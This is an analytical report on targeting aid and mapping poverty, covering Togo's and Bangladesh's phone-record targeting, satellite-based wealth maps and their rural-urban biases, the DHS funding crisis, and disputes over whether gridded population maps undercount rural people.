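Aiken and colleagues checked whether the phone method treated some groups worse than others. They compared each household's predicted rank with its true rank. They also compared the share of each group that the method would select with the share that was truly poor. They found no sign that the method wrongly excluded women more often than men, and no significant exclusion of particular ethnic groups, religions or age groups. Choosing whole prefectures or cantons produced larger imbalances.

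This result is useful, but it concerns a different model from the one that chose the recipients. The phone survey did not cover all the relevant characteristics, so the researchers used the 2018–2019 survey and a national model trained on it. They also classified each household by its head. A woman with her own SIM card was counted as part of a male-headed household if the head was a man, even though Novissi paid individuals.

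The audit also left out households that the phone records did not cover. Of the 6,171 households in the survey, 4,171 had given a number that appeared in the records. Women headed 23 per cent of these households, compared with 45 per cent of the households that had given no number, so the audit left out many of the women it was meant to protect.

A method can pass such an audit and still exclude far more women than men. For example, if 330 of 1,000 poor women and 710 of 1,000 poor men owned phones, and a model correctly selected half of the phone owners in each group, an audit of phone owners would find an exclusion error of 50 per cent for both sexes. Among all the poor, however, the programme would reach only 165 women and 355 men, so the exclusion error would be 84 per cent for women and 65 per cent for men.

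Comparing the share of a group that is selected with the share that is poor also doesn't show whether the method selected the right people. If 29 of 100 women are poor and the method selects 29 women, the two shares agree even if most of the selected women are not poor. Comparing ranks only partly addresses this problem, because it shows only whether a group as a whole ranks too high or too low.

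*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the accuracy of models trained on Togo's phone data also varies across the country. The paper describes this as unsurprising because phone ownership and use vary from place to place.

To learn how Novissi treated women or ethnic minorities, researchers would have needed to visit a random sample of homes, including those without phones, in the 100 cantons after the payments. They had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 but postponed it indefinitely because of a resurgence of Covid-19.

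### How quickly the model aged

The model benefited from new data because the survey ended only weeks before registration opened. To measure the effect of using data about 18 months old, Aiken and colleagues used the 7,064 respondents whose numbers had already been active in 2019. For each method, the table shows how many of the people it selects are truly poor.

| Method | Share of selected people who are truly poor |
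|---|---|
| New model, new phone records | 51% |
| Old model, new phone records | 46% |
| Old model, old phone records | 44% |
| Poorest prefectures first | 43% |
| Poorest cantons first | 34% |

The loss of 10 to 14 per cent leaves the phone method only 1 to 3 percentage points ahead of choosing the poorest prefectures, and a difference of one point is within the margin of error. The old model still did much better than choosing the poorest cantons.

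Part of the loss may come from a change of population rather than from age, because the old model was trained on a national survey conducted in people's homes and the test covered rural phone users. On the other hand, the test leaves out 21 per cent of the respondents because their numbers did not exist on the network in 2019. A programme using records that old could not have scored them.

### Bangladesh: phones, interviews and neighbours

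The Togo study could not compare phone records with the judgement of neighbours, and its comparison with a proxy means test left out households without phones. A later study in Bangladesh made both comparisons and included households without phones. For *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues worked with GiveDirectly on a programme that paid about $300 to each of 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. They measured consumption in 5,006 households, obtained phone records from all four operators for those who agreed, and held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods where residents ranked every household.

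The programme had places for 21 per cent of households. The figures below show the share of the poorest 21 per cent that each method identified.

| Method | Poorest households found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 32% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 31% |
| Community meeting | 26% |
| Lottery | 21% |

The phone method beat the lottery by 11 percentage points and the proxy means test beat the lottery by 31, a much wider gap between the two methods than in Togo. The researchers attribute some of this gap to the small area they studied, where households are more alike than across a whole country. Missing phones do not explain it, because only 4 per cent of households had none and these were no poorer on average than the rest. A rule that counted households without phones as poor would therefore not have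 helped here.

GiveDirectly describes the pilot more favourably, saying that phone-based selection "matched survey-based methods" at lower cost. Its accuracy did match that of the neighbours' private ratings, which interviewers collected during the household survey, but not that of the proxy means test or the scorecard.

The low figure for community meetings is harder to interpret, because the organisers asked residents who had the lowest socio-economic status, but the researchers scored the answers against consumption. Residents were more likely than the formula or the phone model to choose widows and widowers. They may have misjudged consumption, or they may have thought that widowhood mattered regardless of consumption.

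In an October 2024 survey of 1,100 households, respondents were also 35 percentage points more likely to call selection at community meetings fair than phone-based selection. But the meetings were more recent, were held in public and had given out about $9 per household, while hardly anybody had explained the phone method. The survey therefore cannot separate people's views of the method from the effects of these other differences.

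### When lower cost outweighs accuracy

Money spent on finding poor households can't be given to them, so a cheaper method can do more good even if it is less accurate. In Bangladesh, interviews for a proxy means test cost about $1.25 per household, and community meetings cost $2.33. Scoring one more household from phone records costs almost nothing. Both the proxy means test and the phone model also need a consumption survey for training, which cost $46,600.

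To weigh accuracy against cost, Aiken and colleagues value a household's consumption c at

U = c^(1−σ) / (1−σ), with σ = 3.

An extra dollar is then worth c^(−3) to a household with consumption c, so it counts eight times as much for a household that consumes half as much. The researchers add up this value over all households after the payments and express each method's gain as a share of the gain from perfect selection at no cost.

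For GiveDirectly's Bangladeshi programme, which had $5 million and screened about 100,000 households, the proxy means test achieved 58.5 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 45.1 per cent for phone records and 38.8 per cent for community meetings. The phone method would have allowed payments of $236 instead of $229, too small a difference to make up for its errors.

With Togolese data, the order reversed. The researchers assumed the same budget, 207,000 households to screen and a more typical interview cost of $4. Phone records achieved 68.1 per cent of the possible gain and the proxy means test 65.7 per cent. Phone records allowed payments only about 5 per cent larger ($82 instead of $78), so they must have reached the very poorest, who dominate this measure, nearly as well as the proxy means test did.

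The Togolese result favours phone records partly because it covers only households with a number in those records, while the Bangladeshi result includes households without phones and gives them the lowest priority. Both also seem to count only the $46,600 survey as the cost of the phone method. They leave out the researchers' time, which a government without its own data scientists would have to pay for.

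The budget per household screened matters most in these calculations. When interviews cost $4 each, phone records did better at budgets below about $15 per household on the Bangladeshi data and below about $51 on the Togolese data. Many national programmes have small budgets for the number of people they must screen, and the researchers estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. The 30 per cent figure is reliable only if the evidence from phone owners in Togo is.

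*Poverty Mapping*, a review from July 2026, still cites Togo as evidence that phone data can support rapid aid in a crisis. It also reports that in Afghanistan phone records scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to 0.73 for a list of possessions and 0.71 for measured consumption. Those scores come from the 535 households with matching phone records, of the 2,814 surveyed, so they are weak evidence about households without a phone.

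After comparing its studies in Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh, GiveDirectly recommends using phone records when better information, such as a recent proxy means test, is missing. The evidence supports that advice for emergencies, provided that somebody first runs a new survey to train the model and finds another way to enrol people without phones.

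## Satellite wealth maps: ten countries compared

Before the Togolese government ranked phone users, it used a wealth map derived from satellite images to decide which cantons to pay. A wealth map estimates the wealth of every village and neighbourhood in a country, including the many that no survey team has visited, and it covers people without phones. But the estimates come from a model trained on surveyed places. Such models are good at distinguishing towns from countryside and often much worse at distinguishing poor villages from better-off ones, or poor urban neighbourhoods from rich ones.

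### From a survey to a map

The labels usually come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which are standardised household surveys. They have taken place in over 90 low- and middle-income countries, roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. Interviewers ask what a household owns, and statisticians combine the answers into an asset index. They can choose the weights with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between households. In the ten-country study *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock did this for Mexico with twelve items, including a car, a refrigerator and hot water. The index captured 34 per cent of the variation in who owned what, so the label is a rough summary even before a model tries to predict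 it from satellite images.

Analysts then average the index over the households in each survey cluster, which is roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood.

The ten-country study then used MOSAIKS, a public set of image features, to turn the satellite image of each place into numbers. Thousands of small filters with random patterns pass over each square kilometre, and each gives a number for how strongly its pattern appears there. Nobody designs the filters to detect roofs or roads, but there are so many that some respond to the textures of roofs and roads. The researchers averaged the results over the area around each cluster, which gave about 4,000 features per place.

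A regression links these features to wealth. In nine of the ten countries there were fewer training places than features, so ordinary least squares could have matched every training label exactly and still predicted badly elsewhere. The researchers used ridge regression instead, which minimises

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ bⱼ²,

where yᵢ is the measured wealth of place i, ŷᵢ is its prediction and bⱼ is the weight on feature j. The second term penalises large weights, and the researchers chose its strength, λ, by trying out values on parts of the training data. The finished model can predict wealth wherever there is an image.

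### Why the published locations are wrong

The DHS Program deliberately publishes inaccurate locations to protect respondents' privacy. Its field teams record most clusters to within 15 metres, according to The DHS Program's *GPS Data Collection*, and staff then move each point in a random direction. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) gives the distance as 0 to 2 km for urban clusters and 0 to 5 km for rural ones, except that 1 per cent of rural clusters can move up to 10 km. Rural clusters therefore move about 2.5 km on average.

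The wealth figure remains correct, but analysts pair it with an image centred on a different place. If a poor fishing village lies 3 km from a market town, its published location may fall on the edge of the town, and the training data then link dense roofs and paved roads with poverty. Across thousands of clusters, such mismatches weaken the relationship between images and wealth, so predictions shrink further toward the mean.

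Analysts usually respond by using an image that covers a larger area. The ten-country study averaged features over a radius of 2 to 5 km, which nearly always includes the true location but loses detail. If the centres of two urban neighbourhoods are 1 km apart, circles of 2 km radius around them overlap by about two-thirds, so a model can hardly distinguish the neighbourhoods even if one is rich and the other poor.

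Pettersson and Daoud instead tried assigning each label to all the known settlements within the possible distance, weighted by the probability that each was the true location. R² fell from 0.55 to 0.47. They suggest that their list of settlements was too incomplete and that the weights should have favoured large settlements, which the DHS is more likely to sample. Their formula may also be at fault, because it treats all points within 5 km of a rural cluster as nearly equally likely. Under the rule they describe, a settlement 1 km away is about four times as likely as one 4 km away.

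Displacement also affects the test data. A model may predict a village's wealth badly simply because it was given an image of the wrong place, and that part of the error disappears when officials look up the village's real location on the finished map.

### How much of the skill is telling town from country

The ten-country study used DHS data for Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines. For the other three countries, it used as labels an asset index for municipalities in Mexico, estimated consumption for villages and towns in India, and household income for larger areas in the United States. For each country, the researchers trained the model on a random three-quarters of the places and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 100 times with different splits and averaged the results.

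The main measure of accuracy was rank correlation, which is 1 if predicted and measured wealth put places in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural figures was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Rural places were harder to rank in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban places were harder in the other seven countries.

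Some of this drop occurs because places within a group differ less from each other. Suppose measured wealth has a standard deviation of 1 across a country but only 0.6 among villages, and the estimates add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both cases. The correlation is then 0.86 for the country and 0.71 for the villages. The lower figure is still the relevant one for an official choosing between villages.

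In a second test, the researchers checked how much of the accuracy could come from recognising towns. They trained another model on the same images to predict only whether a place was urban, then compared its predictions with measured wealth. These predictions ranked places by wealth almost as well as the model trained on wealth did in Honduras (a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.82) and Peru (0.74, compared with 0.83). The gap was wider in Kenya (0.55, compared with 0.77). In India and the United States, where towns are not much richer than the countryside in these data, the urban predictions had a correlation of only about 0.25 with wealth, while the wealth model still exceeded 0.7. The images therefore contain other information about wealth, but how much of it the model can use varies by country.

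### Separating image bias from ordinary noise

In all ten countries, the predictions were too high on average for rural places and too low for urban ones. Shrinkage toward the mean would produce this pattern by itself, because urban places are richer on average.

Errors in ranking are harder to interpret. Any error tends to move the poorest places up a wealth ranking and the richest down, because the poorest place cannot fall further and the richest cannot rise. Since most of the poorest places are rural, even unbiased errors would make rural places rank too high. To test whether the satellite images added further bias, the researchers added random noise to measured wealth, with the same mean squared error as the satellite predictions, and ranked the places again.

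The noise made rural places rank too high in most countries, usually by more than the satellite predictions did. In the Philippines and the United States, the satellite predictions instead ranked rural places too low.

Satellite predictions rank places less accurately than measured wealth with added noise, even when the squared errors are equal, because noise spreads values out while a regression compresses them. With an R² of 0.5, the correlation with measured wealth is about 0.71 for a least-squares prediction and 0.82 for the noisy data. Yet the satellite predictions usually overrate rural areas less than the noisy data do, which strengthens the case that something in the images works against ordinary shrinkage.

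The researchers think this happens because the models associate built-up land with wealth and so overestimate the wealth of poor urban neighbourhoods, which look more like other parts of town than like a poor village. They looked for both mechanisms across the 100 random splits but found only weak evidence. In Kenya, rural places tended to receive less simulated aid in the splits where predictions shrank more (correlation −0.31). In the United States, rural places tended to receive more aid in the splits where predicted wealth more closely followed predicted urban status (correlation 0.47). Most of the other correlations were small enough to be due to chance.

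### Who would receive aid

The researchers simulated a programme that pays every household in the poorest fifth of places. When they selected places by predicted wealth, they correctly identified 54 to 71 per cent of these places and missed 29 to 46 per cent (the exclusion error). In separate simulations for urban and rural programmes, they correctly identified 46 to 65 per cent of the poorest fifth of urban places and 38 to 73 per cent of the poorest fifth of rural places.

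The table shows what share of the selected places would be rural in the national programme.

| Country | Rural share, using measured wealth | Rural share, using predicted wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% |
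| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% |

In eight countries the countryside received slightly too little, and in the Philippines and the United States slightly too much. Differences of 1 to 5 percentage points look small, but they can matter a great deal to the smaller group. In the Philippines, the urban share of the selected places falls from 9.7 to 6.4 per cent, so poor urban neighbourhoods lose a third of their places. (These are shares of places, not people. Converting them would require population counts, which have errors of their own.)

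### Two corrections and what they require

Recalibrating urban and rural averages separately widens the predicted wealth gap between them, so it always moves aid towards rural areas. This helps where shrinkage causes most of the error, but it can worsen the imbalance in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas already received too much aid.

The researchers also tried separate cut-offs for rural and urban areas. If the training data show that 90 per cent of the poorest fifth are rural, officials select 90 per cent of the areas from a rural list and the rest from an urban one. In all ten countries this brought the rural and urban shares close to those that measured wealth would have given. The researchers had expected this, because splitting the data at random gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of poor rural and urban areas. The method also does not change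 the order within each list.

Both corrections need official records of which places are urban. When the researchers used satellite predictions of urban status instead, neither correction reliably reduced the imbalance. The wealth and urban predictions come from the same image features, so the urban predictions add little new information. Official records also follow different standards. In the study's data, a Mexican municipality is rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500, while an American area can be rural if its largest town has almost 20,000.

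### What a random test can miss

Nearby villages tend to have similar soil, roads, markets and wealth. If analysts pick test villages at random, many will be close to a training village, and their images may even overlap. A model can then do well on the test by associating a particular district's appearance with its wealth, which doesn't help in a district without a survey.

Suppose a model's average error is 8 points for villages within 10 km of a training village and 14 points for villages farther away. If nine in ten test villages are within 10 km, the test will show an average error of 8.6 points. Officials who use the map in a region that interviewers could not enter, perhaps because of fighting, should expect an average error of 14 points.

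The usual safeguard is to separate the training and test data by area, so that whole districts or countries are left out of training. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock used random splits instead, because they were easier to apply consistently across ten countries and because they better represented how governments would use such maps, which is to fill gaps within a surveyed country. The second reason is sound when the surveyed places are a random sample of the whole country, because an unsurveyed village is then typically about as close to a surveyed one as a test village is to a training village. It doesn't hold for regions the survey skipped or for countries without a survey.

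Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that predictions for unsurveyed parts of East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in wealthier, urbanised ones. Methods that let the relationship between predictors and wealth vary from place to place improved overall accuracy but helped little where predictions had been worst. Ru and colleagues recommend more representative training data and better satellite indicators of rural poverty.

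### Nigeria's use of a wealth map

In January 2021 the Nigerian government chose a satellite-based map to guide the expansion of cash transfers to the urban poor. The main argument for the map was that it had an estimate for every ward, the smallest administrative area in Nigeria. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) notes that the 2018 DHS had interviewed households in only 13.8 per cent of wards.

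Smythe and Blumenstock tested the map against a separate survey of 22,110 households not used in training. The map's estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with wealth in the separate survey in wards where the DHS had interviewed people, and 0.76 in wards without DHS data. Among wards where the separate survey had reached more than 20 households, and so measured wealth more precisely, the correlation was 0.87, both overall and in those without DHS data.

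This is stronger evidence than a random split of one survey, because it uses independent data and tests the map in wards without DHS interviews, which the map was meant to cover. But these wards are scattered among surveyed ones. The test therefore shows that the map can fill gaps between surveyed places, and is weaker evidence of its accuracy in a large region that interviewers never reached.

They also simulated a programme for 7.3 million people, a tenth of Nigeria's poor. If the government selected whole wards using the map, 92 per cent of recipients would be poor, compared with 79 per cent using the DHS with imputed values for missing wards. Nearly a million more poor people would receive money. If the government selected whole states instead, the DHS would do better (80 per cent compared with 68), because it is designed to be representative of each state.

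The DHS did badly at ward level mainly because it had no data for most wards. Where it had data, 92 per cent of recipients were poor, the same share as with the map. The map's advantage is therefore its coverage rather than its accuracy in any given ward.

The national test also doesn't show how well the map found poor people in towns, which was the government's purpose. In the ten-country study, Nigeria was one of seven countries where wealth rankings based on satellite images were less accurate for urban places than for rural ones. That study used a different model, so its results don't measure the accuracy of the government's map in towns, but they are a reason to test urban wards separately.

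### The comparison with older statistical methods

Statisticians also fill gaps in surveys using small area estimation. In its classic form, they use a survey to model how consumption depends on housing, schooling and similar characteristics, then apply the model to every household in a census that recorded the same characteristics. This gives a poverty rate for each small area, but it requires a census, preferably a recent one.

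Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025), in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, compared the two approaches using Mexico's 2015 Intercensal Survey, which is large enough that they could treat it as a census and its local poverty rates as the truth. According to the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, they drew 500 samples from the survey, mapped poverty from each sample with several methods, and compared the maps with those rates. The machine-learning method was gradient boosting, which the Togo study also used.

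Machine learning with satellite data did worse than the traditional methods, mainly because the satellite data predicted poverty poorly. The algorithm also contributed, since it produced more biased estimates than the traditional methods when given the same predictors, especially for the poorest areas. In the working-paper version, however, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) had found that machine learning could rival the traditional methods, although maps using only public geographic data performed poorly there too.

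The study also questions how analysts usually test wealth maps. Most compare predictions with survey averages, which are imprecise for small areas. If 40 per cent of a village's households are poor and interviewers visit 20 of them at random, the survey figure has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect map would appear to make errors. Correlation also cannot detect a constant bias. If a map overstates poverty by 10 percentage points in every district, its correlation with the true rates is still 1. The correlations for Nigeria have this limitation, but a constant bias would not affect the simulated programme, because it depends on how wards rank.

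Mexico is a single country with good census data, but many poorer countries have no recent census. Tzavidis, Perfetti Villa and Chasiotis (2026), in *On the use of geospatial data in small area estimation*, studied this problem in Mozambique using censuses from 2007 and 2017. The classic household method worked best with the 2017 census. With the 2007 census, it underestimated consumption in some areas, particularly towns, because housing and energy sources had changed. Statistical models using satellite-derived predictors and no census gave better estimates than the household method with the 2007 census.

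In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a household-level model using satellite data alone performed poorly. Tzavidis and colleagues suspect that income there depends on jobs, benefits and housing costs, which images do not capture well. Models of whole districts that combined satellite and administrative data did much better. The choice between methods therefore depends on how old the census is and how visible poverty is from above. Satellite-derived predictors can also have gaps. Google's building data lacked footprints in parts of Mozambique, so the researchers added Microsoft's.

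### How uncertain each estimate is

An official can't tell from a map's overall R² how far off the estimate for one village may be. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Beyond Point Predictions* by giving each estimate a 90 per cent prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. They trained a model on satellite images of roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries to predict an asset index from 0 to 100, and kept the training and test areas apart.

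The model used quantile regression to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles for each neighbourhood, giving 90% intervals. The researchers then adjusted these intervals using conformal prediction. For example, if the raw intervals contain the true value for 880 of 1,000 neighbourhoods not used in training, analysts calculate how far they must extend every interval to capture 900, perhaps 0.8 points at each end. They then extend the intervals for all new neighbourhoods by the same amount.

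R² was 0.75, near the top of the range for such maps, but the median interval was 28.7 points wide. An interval of that width centred on the average score runs from 18 to 47, which spans homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators. About 40 per cent of neighbourhoods in the data fall within that range. The displacement of published cluster locations may be one reason the intervals are so wide. The images cover squares 6.7 km wide, and under the DHS displacement rule about a quarter of rural clusters lie outside the square around their published location.

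Wide intervals cause trouble when eligibility depends on a fixed line. With the line at 20 points, the simple predictions misclassified 20 per cent of the neighbourhoods below it and 13 per cent of those above it. One would expect more mistakes among the poor, because the predictions shrink toward an average of about 32. Pettersson and colleagues then allowed the method to leave uncertain cases undecided. It could classify 69 per cent of neighbourhoods while misclassifying only 5 per cent of each group.

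They propose sending survey teams to the undecided places. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than paying everyone or surveying everyone. The size of the advantage over a full survey depends on the assumed total budget, which equals the cost of surveying every neighbourhood. If officials may not miss any eligible neighbourhood, a full survey therefore leaves no money for aid. A full survey would compare much better if surveys were cheaper or the budget were larger.

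The 90 per cent guarantee also holds only on average, and only if the neighbourhoods used for the adjustment resemble those where officials apply the map. If two-thirds of neighbourhoods are rural, the intervals could contain the true value 95 per cent of the time in the countryside and 80 per cent in towns and still meet the overall target. Similarly, the overall share of eligible neighbourhoods left out could stay within a set limit while the share among the urban poor is much higher. Pettersson and colleagues suggest adjusting the intervals separately for such groups, where survey data allow, and running a small new survey in each region that uses the map.

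### Pre-trained models still need local labels

Newer systems may extract more from the images. A pre-trained geospatial model learns general patterns from large archives of satellite data and summarises each location in a short list of numbers, which analysts can use instead of features such as those from MOSAIKS. Google's AlphaEarth produces 64 numbers per location. Pettersson and Daoud used it with 37 DHS surveys from 25 African countries, and their data took up 46 megabytes, compared with 51.5 gigabytes for the equivalent images.

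The summaries explained about 55 per cent of the variation in wealth in surveys kept out of training. Some countries, such as Kenya, had another survey in the training data, so this was not a pure test of new countries. The result also isn't a fair measure of what AlphaEarth can do, because the researchers averaged its numbers within 500 metres of each published location, and about nine in ten rural clusters are truly located outside that circle.

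Salas (2026) obtained an R² of 0.68 with pre-trained models on a grid of 469-metre cells, better than other machine-learning methods. But the labels were estimates from a model trained on census data, so this figure has the same weakness as the Togolese test against a proxy means test score.

*Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data* (Metz, Haggard and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaEarth along with summaries of phone records and Google search data to predict 15 indicators from health records for areas around health facilities in Malawi. The new features predicted 13 of them better than simple interpolation between neighbouring areas. Predictions of malnutrition and tuberculosis rates were poor, possibly because these indicators had the fewest areas with usable data, though they may also be harder to predict from such sources. Better features let a model learn more from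 each label, but it still needs wealth measurements from a place to learn how images relate to wealth there.

### The survey programme after the American cuts

The DHS Program, the main supplier of those labels, nearly stopped work in 2025. The US government had funded it for 40 years through its aid agency, USAID. In February, the government ended a $236.8 million contract, due to run from 2024 to 2029, with ICF, the company that runs the surveys. The cancellation halted more than two dozen surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

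The Gates Foundation gave the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program a three-year, $39 million grant in July 2025, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million, as PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports from a meeting in May 2026. By then 15 surveys were under way, and the programme had released six new datasets in six months. Data from more than 470 past surveys remain free to use, according to The DHS Program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

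The programme has survived, but it does less than before, and some countries are still looking for money. At the same meeting, Mark Mather of PRB, an American population research organisation, warned that if the programme splits into separate national efforts, richer countries will carry on while others drop out. That would harm wealth maps more than losing the same number of surveys evenly across countries. Models would have to predict wealth in whole countries with no recent labels, where a random test is a poor guide to accuracy and nobody has the data to recalibrate the results.

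A United Nations task force plans to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had limited success in attracting other donors.

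## Population maps: counting people in rural areas

A wealth map estimates how poor a village is, but not how many people live there. Governments and aid agencies often use gridded population maps to decide how much medicine a district needs or where to build a clinic. These maps divide a country into squares, typically 100 metres to 1 kilometre wide, and estimate how many people live in each. Most start from a census. They can be wrong because the census missed people or because the mapmakers put people in the wrong squares. Since 2025, researchers have argued over how much each problem contributes to errors in rural areas.

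### Spreading a census over a grid

Census results usually come as totals for districts or other administrative areas. The simplest maps, such as Gridded Population of the World (GWP), spread each total evenly over the area. Other maps are designed to place people where they are likely to live. According to *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025), the European Commission's GHS-POP map divides the total in proportion to building volume. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, divides it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs include infrastructure and night-time lights.

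Suppose a district has 11,000 inhabitants, and the census counts 10,000 of them. Satellites detect 1,600 buildings in the town, 300 in the valley and 100 in the hills, where trees hide many houses. A map that divides the census count evenly among the detected buildings then assigns five people to each building.

| Part of the district | True population | Census count | Map with even spreading | Map based on buildings |
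|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town (5 km²) | 6,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 8,000 |
| River valley (15 km²) | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Hills (80 km²) | 2,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 500 |
| Total | 11,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both maps show only half of the valley's inhabitants, although the census missed a sixth of them. With better building data, the model could assign more people to the valley and fewer to the town, but the total would stay at 10,000 because the model only divides up the number it starts with. A map can also undercount a valley while overcounting the countryside as a whole. Spreading people evenly puts 9,500 in the valley and hills together, nearly twice the true number.

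### A check from dam projects

Analysts usually test population maps against census counts for smaller areas. This reveals misplaced people but not people the census missed, because they are absent from both the map and the counts. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) uses counts of people displaced by reservoirs, which don't depend on a census. Everybody who lives in the area has to move before a reservoir fills. Dam companies usually keep precise counts of these people because they owe them compensation, according to Aalto University's *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*.

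The researchers took the number of resettled people from an international register of large dams and matched each dam to an outline of its reservoir, usually drawn from satellite images. They then added up the population that each map showed inside the outline, using the map year that fell 5 to 9 years before the dam was completed. The outlines were on average 18.8 per cent smaller than the reported reservoirs, so they multiplied the maps' figures by 1.23.

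The final sample had 307 sites in 35 countries, with map years from 1975 to 2010. For each map, the researchers calculated

bias = (total population on the map − total resettled) / total resettled.

All five maps had a large negative bias, which the table shows as an undercount. The number of sites differs between maps because some cover fewer years.

| Map | Map years tested | Sites | Undercount |
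|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | 2000–2010 | 63 | 53% |
| GWP | 2000–2010 | 63 | 65% |
| GRUMP | 1990–2000 | 112 | 67% |
| LandScan | 2000–2010 | 63 | 68% |
| GHS-POP | 1975–2010 | 307 | 84% |

Large reservoirs dominate these percentages because the formula adds up people across all sites. Half of the sites had fewer than 1,900 inhabitants, while one had 900,000, about a quarter of everyone in the sample.

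### From reservoirs to the whole countryside

Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that their sites are not a statistically representative sample. One of the journal's reviewers wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2025) that the study generalized too far from small settlements near reservoirs to rural areas as a whole. Reservoirs fill river valleys, which often have steep sides. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, point out that WorldPop's model takes such features into account, so its errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere.

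China has 203 of the 307 sites. Without them, WorldPop's undercount rises from 53 to 71 per cent and GRUMP's falls from 67 to 12 per cent, according to the study's supplementary information. The researchers recommend WorldPop for large-scale work because it had the smallest bias, but that advice depends heavily on its very accurate population estimate for one site, the largest Chinese reservoir.

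There is also little evidence that the maps have improved. WorldPop's undercount fell from about 80 per cent for 2000 to 32 per cent for 2010, but the 2010 figure comes from only six sites. The study could not test later maps, which can use much better building data.

The resettlement counts have errors too. Families may register extra relatives to get more compensation, which would exaggerate the maps' undercount. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suggest the opposite, that dam authorities may report too few people to play down the harm. Some people may also have left before the map year. Koebe and colleagues give the example of Germany's Brombachsee, where the project took almost 30 years and settlements were bought up early on. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated their analysis with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and got similar results, except that LandScan's undercount fell to 42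 per cent. Those maps would still be too recent to include people who left early in a project as long as Brombachsee's.

Koebe and colleagues also object to the factor of 1.23, but this factor raises the maps' figures and so makes the undercount look smaller. Their point about tiny sites is better, because a small error there can be a large percentage. Only about 13 people lived at another German site, for example, where the error was five or six people. Such errors matter for the study's country results but hardly affect the pooled totals.

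### Missing or misplaced?

The most serious objection comes from people who make the maps. In their reply to the study, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025) explain that the models treat lakes and reservoirs as permanent and do not record buildings that have since disappeared. If mapmakers produce a map of the year 2000 after a valley has flooded, the model may treat a village's site as water and place the villagers on dry land nearby, where they are still counted in the total.

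The country results support this explanation for GHS-POP, which missed more than 90 per cent of the people in 28 of the 35 countries, including Finland, Australia and New Zealand. Censuses in those three countries are unlikely to have missed nine in ten residents of these valleys. GWP does not rely on detecting buildings, but it spreads people evenly, which would still undercount a valley where people live closer together than in the surrounding hills.

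Uhl and colleagues estimate that reservoirs cause such misplacement for less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences between the maps largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to 5 kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This suggests that the maps differ mainly in where they place people within a small area. But because all the maps rely on censuses, comparing them with each other cannot show that the censuses counted everyone.

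Applying the undercounts reported by Láng-Ritter and colleagues to the world's rural population gives implausible numbers. Koebe and colleagues apply undercounts of 32 to 80 per cent to the 3.24 billion rural people recorded for 2010 and get 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people. The strict calculation gives even more, because an undercount is a share of the true population. If 3.24 billion were only 68 per cent of the true number, 1.5 billion people would be missing, and if it were 20 per cent, 13 billion would be. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had asked in their paper whether global totals might miss a significant part of the population. In a later note on the university's page, they said that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted, and that their study does not estimate the effect on the world total.

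Misplacement also occurs far from dams. The Mexican study compared GHS-POP with census tracts in metropolitan areas and found that the map tended to put too many people in the centre and too few in outlying areas. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* used a simulated population for a region of Namibia, so the researchers knew where everyone lived. Errors in individual grid squares differed greatly between town and countryside, but old or inaccurate census data seemed to have little effect on them.

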